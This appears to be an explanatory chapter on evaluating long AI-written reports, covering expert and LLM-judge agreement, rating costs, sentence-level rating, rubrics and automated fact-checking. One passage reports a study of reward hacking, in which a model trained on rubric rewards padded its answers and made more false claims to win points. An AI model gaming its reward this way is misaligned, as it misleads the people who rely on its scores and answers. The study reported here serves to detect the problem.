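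Errors don't cancel out when they are all in the same direction. The experts ranked Elicit, a research assistant, fifth of the six systems, while the LLM judge ranked it second. Without Elicit, the correlation between the two rankings rose to 0.70, though removing the system they disagreed on most was bound to raise it. The researchers had put all the reports into one format so that raters wouldn't recognise them, and they suspect this made Elicit's reports look worse than its makers intended.

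### Overall preference and separate criteria

Two raters can give two reports the same scores on every criterion and still prefer different reports. Suppose both raters give report A 5 out of 5 for coverage and 2 for sources, and give report B 3 for coverage and 5 for sources. If the first rater puts 70% of the weight on coverage and 30% on sources, A wins by 4.1 to 3.6. If the second reverses those weights, B wins by 4.4 to 2.9. Their recorded preferences would show only which report each rater chose. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), at least three experts compared each pair of reports, considering usefulness, coherence, completeness and how well each met the user's need, but the dataset's label for each pair was a single majority vote.

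Hwang and colleagues therefore also had experts judge reports on separate criteria. The experts marked irrelevant passages, rated coverage from 1 to 5, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. Then they ranked the three reports as before. The whole task took 90 minutes, about twice as long as ranking alone, and judging every sentence would take even longer.

They did this in two settings. As near experts, they chose 20 existing questions in or close to their specialty. As deep experts, they wrote 25 new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. The next table shows how often the LLM judge's score on each criterion favoured the report the experts preferred.

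| LLM judge's criterion | Near experts, overall preference | Near experts, same criterion | Deep experts, overall preference | Deep experts, same criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Keeping to the question | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Claims with full support | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Relevant citations | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |

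The judge's coverage scores looked almost useless when the researchers compared them with the experts' overall preferences, but they matched the experts' ratings of coverage much better. Overall preferences alone can't show whether a judge measures coverage badly or the experts cared more about something else.

Agreement on citations rose clearly only when near experts judged whether claims had full support. The other citation figures barely changed, perhaps because the experts and the LLM judge had often checked different claims. In a follow-up, 15 other researchers judged the same 80 claims as the LLM judge. They agreed with it 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported the claim.

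The experts also seemed to weigh the criteria differently. One expert's rankings mostly followed their own ratings of coverage and relevance, while another's depended more on whether citations supported the claims. Each expert ranked only about ten sets of reports, so these individual patterns are uncertain.

Overall preference can also be easier to predict than the reasons for it. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built an LLM judge that matched people's overall preference on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, or 86%. It matched their preference about the quality of the evidence on only 59%, and it missed all seven ties. Checking important claims against sources didn't change the 86% figure. Perhaps few of those claims were wrong, or perhaps the people hadn't checked them.

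### Near experts and deep experts

The LLM judge agreed more closely with near experts than with deep experts. Its overall score correlated at 0.50 with near experts' preferences and at 0.25 with deep experts'. Its scores on each of the four criteria also correlated less with the experts' ratings in the deep setting.

Hwang and colleagues think the judge has enough knowledge to estimate how a general researcher would assess a report, but lacks a specialist's particular expectations. For example, someone who knows the literature on a topic may expect a claim to cite more of it. Deep experts had also written the questions, so they knew exactly what they wanted to find out.

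The evidence for this difference is weak. The judge and the experts preferred the same report in 39 of 60 pairs in the near setting and 43 of 75 in the deep one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The deep setting also used different questions, added the mathematician, and replaced Elicit with another system.

A second experiment tested how readily the experts would change their minds. The researchers showed them 151 passages from 20 reports, ten from each setting, where the experts had disagreed with the LLM judge about relevance. They included the judge's reasoning where available. The experts could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the disagreement subjective. In both settings they kept their verdict about 15% to 17% of the time. Near experts switched to the judge's verdict more often, while deep experts more often called the disagreement subjective. This gap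 between the groups was statistically significant, though only a few people made all the decisions.

A near expert may be right to switch to the judge's verdict if the judge's reasoning supplies a detail they didn't know, but their agreement is then weaker evidence that both are right. Huang and colleagues found the same problem between human annotators. A second annotator whose specialty differed slightly from the report's topic often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. Even a small mismatch could affect an annotator's work. One who trained language models by reinforcement learning was slower and made more mistakes when checking a report about language models that look up documents.

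Hwang and colleagues recommend using near experts to test a judge meant to imitate general users, and deep experts for criteria that depend on detailed knowledge.

### Why agreement figures are hard to compare

Hwang and colleagues also collected agreement figures from other tests of long reports. These include OpenScholar and ResearchQA, which use research questions, and *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) and *DeepResearchGym* (2025), which cover general topics.

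| Benchmark | Systems compared | Agreement between people | Agreement of LLM judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| *DeepResearchGym* | 7 | kappa 0.87 | kappa 0.72 |

The last row uses kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, while the other rows give raw percentage agreement. If raters choose between two reports and each report wins half the time, a kappa of 0.87 corresponds to about 94% raw agreement, and 68.4% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.37.

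The raters for *DeepResearchGym* had to pick a winner, so they couldn't have the disagreements over ties that lowered Hwang and colleagues' figure. They were seven of the paper's co-authors and probably shared an idea of what a good report looks like. *DeepResearch Bench* used more than 70 people with master's degrees and let each judge at most three questions.

Raters can also seem reliable or unreliable depending on which systems' reports they compare. When Hwang and colleagues looked only at comparisons between the strongest and weakest of their six systems, agreement between experts rose from 55.0% to 73.1%. For the two strongest systems, it was 55.3%.

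An LLM judge can appear to agree with people more often than they agree with each other when it is compared with their majority vote. A majority is easier to match than one person because it leaves out some individual mistakes. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which tests reports that use images as well as text, pairs of experts agreed 69.8% of the time, while the LLM judge matched the majority of three experts 73.5% of the time. If the experts were equally reliable and erred independently, a fourth expert would match the majority about 76% of the time, slightly more often than the judge did.

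### Grading professional work

Employers use long AI outputs as finished work, such as legal memos, spreadsheets and slides. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations compare work by AI models with work by experienced people in the same job. Graders saw the request and any reference files, ranked the unlabelled results, and explained their choices.

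Graders spent over an hour on each comparison on average. Their first comparison on a task took 109 minutes, about a quarter of the 404 minutes an expert needed to do the task. Agreement between graders was still only 70.8%, and it was calculated more leniently than Hwang and colleagues' 55.0%, with half credit when one grader declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Two people guessing at random among a win, a loss and a tie would score 56% this way. Agreement was higher for weaker models, because their work was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

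Presentation considerably affected the ratings. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for document formatting and slide layout. Raters judged 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better. GPT-5 stood out for accuracy but lost mainly because of formatting. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to check its work and inspect every page as an image, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. They also told it to check for correctness and avoid wordiness, so formatting may not explain the whole gain.

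Graders may have been right to care about layout, because a client can't use a slide with half the text cut off. Layout is part of the quality of professional work in a way that it isn't for an answer to a question about garlic. But graders may also have recognized the models by their style. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

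The researchers then had other professionals review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a person's. In 23% of these ratings, the new grader thought GPT-5's version was better. In about 29%, the grader called it bad or catastrophic. About 3% of all the ratings were catastrophic, meaning that using the work could do real harm. Most of the rest considered it usable but weaker than the professional's. All of these had counted equally as losses in the original win rate.

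## What annotation budgets can buy

OpenAI's graders took over an hour to compare two pieces of professional work, and few developers can afford many ratings at that pace. Raters' pay for a study comes to

$$\text{cost} = \text{answers} \times \text{raters per answer} \times \text{hours per rating} \times \text{hourly pay}$$

Short answers can be cheap to rate. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions for $25 an hour. Three physicians rated each answer, and each rating took about four minutes, so the 900 ratings took about 60 hours and cost about $1,500.

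Long reports cost far more to rank. Hwang and colleagues' experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports and were paid about $31 an hour. At 47.5 minutes each, 10,000 such rankings would take about 7,900 hours, or four years of full-time work for one person, and cost about $245,000. InstructGPT's reward model used more than three times as many rankings. If two experts rank each set of reports, as in Hwang and colleagues' study, $245,000 covers only 5,000 questions.

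The formula leaves out the cost of finding and testing raters. Bologna and colleagues ran two pilot studies to check the physicians' clinical knowledge, but they still warn that some credentials could be outdated or false.

### What experts earn in 2026

By 2026, $25 an hour was a very low rate for a physician. The best available pay figures come from companies that recruit experts, mostly as reported in the news.

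| Work | Hourly pay | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | $110 to $250 | Mercor's pages, via Dagens PS |
| Lawyers | $60 to $150 | Mercor's pages, via Dagens PS |
| Finance experts | $60 to $180 | Mercor's pages, via Dagens PS |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | Bloomberg, via PYMNTS |
| Specialists in condensed matter physics | $170 | Bloomberg, via PYMNTS |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | Bloomberg, via PYMNTS |

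At Mercor's rates for physicians, the 60 hours of rating would cost $6,600 to $15,000 instead of $1,500. If software engineers ranked the long reports for $120 an hour, the bill would rise from $245,000 to $950,000.

These are advertised rates, and companies have a reason to advertise their best ones, so averages are more useful for planning. Mercor claimed on its site that it paid an average of $86 an hour in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). An undated Mercor page gives more than $95, and Dagens PS, a Swedish business site, later found $111 on the company's page for experts. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company that the average was about $125. He also said that AI laboratories wanted three to four times as much work as Mercor could supply, so pay may be rising.

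Most people who rate answers earn much less. Dagens PS also cites Mercor's own summary of pay data from three job sites, in which AI trainers average $31 an hour. Hwang and colleagues paid their experts the same rate.

The developer pays more than the rater receives, because the recruiting company takes a share. Mercor says it pays experts over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and its annualized gross revenue passed $2 billion in June. If these figures cover the same period, its clients pay roughly $137 for every $100 experts receive, so an hour of work at the average rate of $111 costs clients about $150.

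### Cutting the time for each rating

A developer who can't lower raters' hourly pay can give them less time for each rating. Halving that time halves the cost of the rating, provided that raters can still finish.

A communications expert, whom the Turkish news site Bianet calls Victoria, worked on a project for a leading AI laboratory. She says the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task, and that workers lost their pay for tasks that ran over. The number of workers on the project also tripled. Her hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks.

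This is one person's account of one project, so it doesn't show how common such limits are. But for a feature in The Verge, Josh Dzieza heard from dozens of workers. In a passage that Longreads reproduces, he writes that earning decent money depends partly on satisfying each platform's "mysterious recipe of productivity metrics."

None of these accounts measures whether the ratings got worse, but a rater who loses the fee for exceeding the time limit has good reason to judge an answer by its layout or ask a chatbot. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique the AI. A company spokeswoman said in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* that some have done so anyway.

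### More answers or more raters?

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between rating more answers and having more people rate each one. If the aim is to estimate the average quality of a model's answers, the estimate can be off by chance for two reasons. Some answers are better than others, so a small sample may be unusually good or bad. Raters also disagree about the same answer.

Let B be the variance in quality between answers and W the variance between raters who judge the same answer. With n answers and k raters for each, the variance of the estimated average is

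$$\frac{B + W/k}{n}$$

Hiring more raters per answer reduces only the second term, while adding answers reduces both. But a new answer may be expensive to prepare, for instance because an expert has to write the question. If preparing an answer costs a and one rating costs c, the study costs n(a + kc). A budget of M therefore buys M/(a + kc) answers, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{(B + W/k)(a + kc)}{M} = \frac{aB + cW + kcB + aW/k}{M}$$

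The first two terms on the right don't depend on k. The third grows as k increases and the fourth shrinks. Their sum is smallest where its derivative, cB − aW/k², is zero, which gives

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{aW}{cB}}$$

More raters per answer are worthwhile when answers are expensive to prepare or raters disagree a lot. If the formula gives less than one, one rater per answer is best.

Suppose raters differ about one answer as much as answers differ from each other, so that W = B. If the questions already exist and a model can answer them for almost nothing, a is close to zero and one rater per answer is best. The 900 ratings that Bologna and colleagues bought could then have covered 900 answers once each instead of 300 answers three times, which would have halved the variance.

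Suppose a physician spends 30 minutes writing each question, while a rating takes four. If both tasks are paid at the same hourly rate, a is 7.5 times c, and the formula gives 2.7 raters per answer. Using three raters per answer would reduce the variance by 18% compared with using one on the same budget.

The formula applies to averages. A developer who needs a reliable verdict on every answer, for example as a gold label, may need several raters even when the questions cost nothing. With only one rater per answer, a developer also can't measure how much raters disagree. To measure this at low cost, Dekoninck and colleagues had a second judge grade about a tenth of the mathematical proofs.

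### Errors that raters share

Dividing W by k assumes that raters' errors are independent, so that one rater's generosity offsets another's strictness. If every rater overrates an answer for the same reason, the average is too high however many people the developer hires. Call this shared error s. The typical size of the total error, measured as a root mean square, is

$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{B + W/k}{n}}$$

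Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, answers and raters each vary with a standard deviation of 15 points (so B = W = 225), and raters overrate the model by 5 points because its answers sound confident. With one rater per answer, the typical error is 5.05 points for 900 answers and 5.00 points for 9,000. At four minutes per rating and $25 an hour, the extra 8,100 ratings would cost the developer $13,500 and reduce the error by about 0.05 points.

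A shared error matters less when a developer only wants to know which of two models is better. If raters overrate both models by 5 points, the gap between their scores stays the same, but if they overrate only the one that sounds more confident, the gap shifts by 5 points in its favour.

Adding raters can make yes-or-no verdicts less accurate. The physicians in the earlier example accepted 65% of the wrong advice that came with a citation, and a majority vote of nine such physicians would accept 83% of it.

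This is why fewer, slower ratings can beat many quick ones. Suppose a two-minute rating has a shared error of 5 points, and a ten-minute rating, which leaves time to check some claims, has a shared error of 1 point. Everything else stays as before, with one rater per answer. The table gives the typical error for the same total rating time.

| Total rating time | Two-minute ratings | Ten-minute ratings |
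|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6.3 points | 8.7 points |
| 2.5 hours | 5.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 hours | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 60 hours | 5.0 points | 1.5 points |

In a very small study, quick ratings are better because chance errors are the bigger problem. When the budget exceeds two and a half hours, the slower ratings are better, and their advantage grows as the budget increases.

All of that advantage comes from the smaller shared error. If the slower raters also overrated the model by 5 points, their typical error after 60 hours would be 5.1 points, slightly larger than the quick raters' error. Extra time helped GPQA's non-experts little, so a developer should test whether it helps before paying for it. A small set of answers with gold labels is enough for a first test.

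### Rating one sentence at a time

Raters can also spend the extra time scoring an answer's sentences separately. Bologna and colleagues compared this with scoring the whole answer. They took 100 questions that patients had sent to K Health, an online clinic, and collected three answers to each, from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians with three to 15 years of experience with patients rated the answers.

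In the whole-answer format, a physician read the answer and rated it on correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. In the sentence format, the same physicians saw the whole answer with one sentence highlighted and rated that sentence on the same criteria. They did this for six randomly chosen sentences per answer.

The next table shows how well the physicians agreed, using a version of kappa that assumes every rating is equally likely by chance.

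| Criterion | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The sentence format improved agreement on correctness, perhaps because a rater can check one claim against what they know. It made agreement on relevance much worse, since a sentence may be relevant only because of the sentences around it. Agreement on risks was poor in both formats. The figure of 0.43 fell to 0.27 when the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one verdict for each answer. Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters find risks hard to judge because they have to work out what the answer should have included.

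The 0.90 for correctness doesn't show that the physicians could find errors, because they approved of almost everything they saw. Average correctness scores in the sentence format ranged from 0.93 to 0.99. If two raters each picked 3% of sentences at random and marked them incorrect, they would agree 94% of the time and this version of kappa would be 0.91, even though they would almost never mark the same sentence.

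The two formats also ranked the sources differently. When physicians rated whole answers, those written by other physicians scored 0.78 for correctness, against 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When they rated sentences, the physicians' answers scored 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. The researchers suspect that whole-answer raters marked the physicians down for being brief. If so, the raters shared an error, and hiring 30 for each answer instead of three would have confirmed the wrong ranking.

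Length probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4's answers averaged 124 tokens, much closer to the physicians' 106 than to Llama's 170, yet they scored about as well as Llama's. There were also no gold labels, so the sentence scores could be misleading rather than the whole-answer scores. A whole-answer rater may have taken points off for a missing fact that a sentence rater would never notice.

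Rating six sentences from an answer took 460 seconds, nearly twice the 239 seconds for rating the whole answer. At that speed, all 900 ratings take 115 hours and cost $2,900 at the original pay. To test whether fewer sentences would be enough, Bologna and colleagues recalculated the scores from random subsets of the existing ratings. Scores from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from all six, and raters differed less about correctness than they did when rating whole answers. The researchers conclude that rating three sentences costs about as much as rating the whole answer and is more reliable for correctness.

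Some of that correlation is automatic, because the three sentences are among the six. Even if each sentence's quality were unrelated to the others', a rater's average for three would correlate at about 0.71 with their average for six. The saving may also be smaller than half, since a physician still has to read the answer to understand a highlighted sentence.

### Rating part of a summary

Bologna and colleagues followed up *LongEval*, an earlier study of long summaries by Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023). *LongEval* began with a survey of 162 papers on systems that write summaries of at least 150 words. In 73% of the papers, the researchers did not have people judge the long summaries, and in 20 papers they complained that such judgments were expensive, difficult or slow.

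In their own tests, Krishna and colleagues used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Raters judged whether each summary was faithful to its source, either by scoring the whole summary or by marking each clause as supported or unsupported. The clause score was the percentage of clauses marked as supported. For the stories, the standard deviation between raters was 18.5 points out of 100 with whole-summary scores and 6.8 with clause scores. For the biomedical articles, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3.

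The figures for the stories show how much a better rating task can help. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so W was about seven times larger for whole summaries. A developer would need to average the scores of about seven whole-summary raters to make the effect of rater differences as small as it is with one clause rater. Some of those differences may be harmless, because a strict rater and a lenient one can give different scores but rank the systems in the same order. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order. The comparison is also imperfect because the whole-summary scores for the stories came from an earlier project with different raters.

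Krishna and colleagues then tested having each rater judge only a random half of the clauses. The resulting scores ranked the summaries much as the full scores did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%. Halving a sample of independent clauses would raise it by 41%, so each extra clause improved precision roughly as much as an independent one would.

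Rating half the clauses saves less than half the work, however. In a related test with the science fiction stories, which are about 5,000 words long, raters took a median of 116 seconds for each of the first five clauses, but 41 seconds per clause overall. The first clauses took longer because raters were still getting to know the story.

### Missing one dangerous sentence

Both studies support sampling to estimate average correctness. A random sample contains, on average, the same share of errors as the full text. It will overstate the error rate in some answers and understate it in others, but over hundreds of answers these differences mostly cancel out.

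But an average can hide a dangerous error. If an answer has eight sentences and one of them could kill someone, it still scores 88%. A rater who judges m of its N sentences, chosen at random, never judges the dangerous one with probability

$$1 - \frac{m}{N}$$

For three sentences out of eight, this is 62.5%. The rater may also judge the dangerous sentence and accept it. If that happens 40% of the time, and an answer counts as dangerous when any rater objects to the sentence, these are the chances that everyone misses it:

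| Sentences rated, out of eight | One rater | Three raters, same sentences | Three raters, separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 65% | 47% |
| 6 | 55% | 30% | 17% |
| 8 | 40% | 6% | 6% |

Giving each rater a separate sample costs nothing extra and helps a good deal. Krishna and colleagues did this because it made their partial scores more accurate. But the table assumes that raters make independent mistakes. If they all wrongly believe that garlic is acidic enough to keep safely in oil, three raters are no better than one at judging that claim.

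A study that samples sentences from each answer can miss every dangerous error and still estimate average accuracy closely. Suppose 300 answers have eight sentences each, three of the answers contain one dangerous sentence, and every other sentence is correct, so 99.9% of sentences are correct overall. If raters judge three random sentences per answer and recognise every error they see, there is a 24% chance that they see none of the dangerous sentences. They would then report 100% accuracy, which is very close to the true average.

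Krishna and colleagues acknowledged that partial rating may not work well for summaries with very few errors. They didn't consider this a problem because the systems they tested made many errors. Newer models make fewer, so the limitation matters more now.

Developers are more likely to find errors if they choose sentences that look risky, as Huang and colleagues did when they picked important or doubtful claims from research reports. In a medical answer, these might be the sentences about doses and emergencies. The error rate among these sentences doesn't estimate the rate for the whole answer, so a developer who wants both rates also needs a random sample.

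Another option is to have someone read the whole answer only to look for danger. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, scoring a whole answer took about as long as scoring three sentences would. If the reader still accepts a dangerous sentence 40% of the time, their miss rate is 40%, compared with 78% for a rater who judges three sentences. The reader's miss rate would be higher if they gave each sentence less attention. But they could also notice a missing warning or two sentences that give conflicting doses, which no sample of single sentences would reveal.

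## Tools and procedures that help raters

A rater checking an answer for dangers will do better with a rubric in which an expert has already listed them. Other aids have a model point out flaws, look up claims, grade the answer or debate another model. These aids change how raters reach a verdict, whereas style control only corrects their votes afterward.

### From a vague criterion to a specific one

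*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood needs in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a measure of dissolved salts), but the dose in the reference answer is only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

A generic rubric might require correct information, but a lay rater can't check that without knowing the right dose. The rubric for this question instead requires the answer to clearly recommend about 150 mEq over the first four hours, which anyone can check by reading it. This specific criterion gives the rater the missing knowledge and leaves less room for length or a confident tone to sway the rating.

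A rubric usually gives each criterion a number of points, with negative points for mistakes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexRubric*, a set of Chinese legal questions, calculate the score as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j p_j m_j}{\sum_j \max(p_j, 0)}$$

where p_j is the number of points for criterion j, and m_j is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

The bicarbonate rubric has 22 positive points. An answer that recommends the full 780 mEq, five times the right dose, could earn 5 points for applying the formula and 3 for using the patient's data, then lose 1 for not mentioning the risk of overcorrection. It would score 7 out of 22, or 32%.

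Another answer might use the patient's data, explain how severe the acidosis is, warn about overcorrection, and ask what caused the acidosis before recommending any dose. It could earn 5 points, or 23%. Yet it may be the better answer, because guidelines generally advise against bicarbonate at this man's pH of 7.05 if the cause is diabetes. A rater who follows the rubric can't give credit for asking about the cause, because no criterion covers it.

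A heavy penalty would fix the first problem. *FinProBench* (2026), a test of financial AI systems, penalizes catastrophic failures this way, whatever else the answer gets right. But someone has to foresee a failure to write a penalty for it.

### What it takes to write a rubric

With a rubric, experts write the grading criteria instead of marking the answers themselves. For LexRubric, legal experts wrote a reference answer to each question and then the criteria. Three different experts worked on each question, over three rounds, and each earned $44.10 to $73.50 per question. The 872 questions cost about $154,000 in total, and 649 passed quality control, so each usable question cost about $237.

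If a lawyer earning $100 an hour would need 15 minutes to mark one answer without a rubric, and applying the rubric costs almost nothing, the rubric pays for itself after about ten answers. It is therefore well worth the money for a developer who trains a model on thousands of answers to the same question, but not for a question that one user asks once.

Reusing criteria makes rubrics faster to write. *FinProBench* first draws up a rubric for a whole occupation, then adapts it to each task. The task rubrics take 60% to 70% of their criteria from the occupation rubric, which cuts the writing time from about four hours to an estimated 35 minutes.

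Chen and colleagues also required each criterion to test only one thing, so citing a law, identifying when it applies and applying it to the facts are three separate criteria. This makes marking easier but can produce too many criteria. *FinProBench* warns that breaking a complex financial task into single facts could produce more than 1,000, and uses about 40 instead.

Experts make mistakes in rubrics just as they do in answer keys. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks in law and finance. Other experts reviewed the criteria, with 93.9% agreement that they were valid. If that means they disputed 6.1% of the criteria, the average rubric contained about one disputed criterion. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which compares machine-written rubrics with expert-written ones, reports errors in three of 45 expert rubrics.

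To find weak rubrics, Chen and colleagues used the rubrics to mark answers from three models of different sizes, and flagged questions where a smaller model scored higher than a larger one. This check takes little effort, but it can flag sound rubrics because the larger model sometimes does give the worse answer. They therefore used an AI-assisted review to try to separate faulty rubrics from faulty answers, and legal experts confirmed every change.

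### Training a model against a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics also work as a training reward. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 health questions, using rewards from an LLM judge. They then used HealthBench's physician-written rubrics to score the model's answers to 1,000 other questions.

| What the LLM judge used during training | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
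| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from reference answers, so an expert who has already written or approved a good answer may not need to write the criteria too. In a separate experiment, a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for individual questions, as the bicarbonate example would suggest.

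But the test also used rubrics, so a model that had learned to satisfy rubrics without giving better answers could have scored well. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a version of the same model on medical and scientific rubrics, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare its answers with the answers it gave before training.

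The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% were for avoiding errors or unwanted content. An expert can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant thing a model might add. During training, the answers grew longer and contained more incorrect claims.

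A model wrote the rubrics, the judges were also models, and no person checked whether they were right to prefer the original answers. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether adding more penalties would help. They did find the same pattern on HealthBench, though, where physicians wrote the criteria and 76% of the points reward including something. The gains that Gunjal and colleagues measured there could therefore hide some loss of quality. But their rubric training also raised scores on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions, which padding can't explain.

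When GPT-4o mini supplied the reward, the trained model also increasingly won points it didn't deserve. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of the undeserved points came from criteria with two requirements, where the answer met only one. The bicarbonate rubric has such a criterion, worth 3 points, which requires the answer to show the calculation before adjusting the dose. A lenient judge could award those points to the answer that recommended 780 mEq.

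### Critiques written by models

A model can also give the rater a critique, which lists possible flaws in the answer. In the garlic example, the critique might include the fact that the bacteria that cause botulism grow without air. A lay rater who would never have thought of botulism can then search for it together with garlic and oil, and quickly find warnings. The critique supplies some of the missing knowledge and saves time by identifying the sentence that matters.

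In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that others had deliberately made misleading.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of computer code to help raters find bugs. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and on code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

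False alarms matter more as answers improve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a model raises a serious objection to 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so 70% of its objections are false alarms. If only 10 answers were wrong, 93% of its objections would be false alarms.

A rater therefore still has to tell a real flaw from an invented one. The botulism objection is easy to confirm, but a lay rater may have no way to check an objection to a lemma in a proof. Even experts can defer to a model's objections, as the near experts in Hwang and colleagues' study sometimes did. A rater may also relax when a critique lists no flaws, which makes any flaws the model missed harder to catch.

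### Checking claims one by one

Other tools check facts automatically. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to split a text into short claims, retrieves relevant Wikipedia passages, and uses a model to check whether the passages support each claim. The score is the share of claims that the passages support.

SAFE, from a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues called *Long-form factuality in large language models*, searches Google instead. It works as follows:

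1. A language model splits the answer into individual claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "garlic".
3. It drops claims that aren't relevant to the question.
4. It writes several search queries for each remaining claim, using earlier results to decide what to search for next.
5. It decides whether the results support the claim.

The garlic answer contains four main claims. A search should support the claims that mould needs air and that oil keeps air out. It should contradict the claims that garlic is acidic enough to keep without vinegar and that bacteria can't grow in the jar. The answer would score 50%, and the rater would know which two claims to distrust.

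If the answer had only said to cover the garlic with oil, because oil keeps air out and mould needs air, it would have scored 100%, since both claims are true. But it would have been just as dangerous, because it still wouldn't have told the user to put the jar in the fridge.

Wei and colleagues found that SAFE, an automatic checker, cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human raters. SAFE and the raters agreed on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If every shared verdict was also right, SAFE was right about 93% of the time. But SAFE and the raters can make the same mistake, and the researchers relied on their own judgment to decide which side was right when the two disagreed. The comparison also favoured SAFE because it could search the whole web, while the human raters had relied on Wikipedia.

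A score based only on the share of true claims would reward a model for saying very little. Wei and colleagues therefore also count how many true claims an answer makes, up to a target number K. If S claims have support and N don't, the score is

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

With K at 64, an answer with 10 true claims and no false ones scores 0.27, while one with 60 true claims and 20 false ones scores 0.83. That scoring may suit someone who wants a broad overview, but the formula doesn't measure whether the extra claims are useful or how much harm the 20 errors would do.

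Splitting an answer into claims can also hide an error in how the claims fit together. In the report on electric buses, separate searches would confirm the bus's range and the route's length without showing that the bus couldn't complete the route. A search may find a source that seems to support a false claim, as with the trial court passage in *Doo v. Packwood*.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge saves the most time because it gives the verdict itself. Developers can also use it to sort the answers so that people mark only some of them.

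In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with experts. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer them. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their own field. Ten lay people per field did the same task. The table shows how often they agreed.

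| Comparison | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay raters | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4 agreed with experts only slightly more often than chance, and agreed with lay raters more often than with experts. The researchers suggest that models learn lay preferences because lay people supply most of the ratings used in training.

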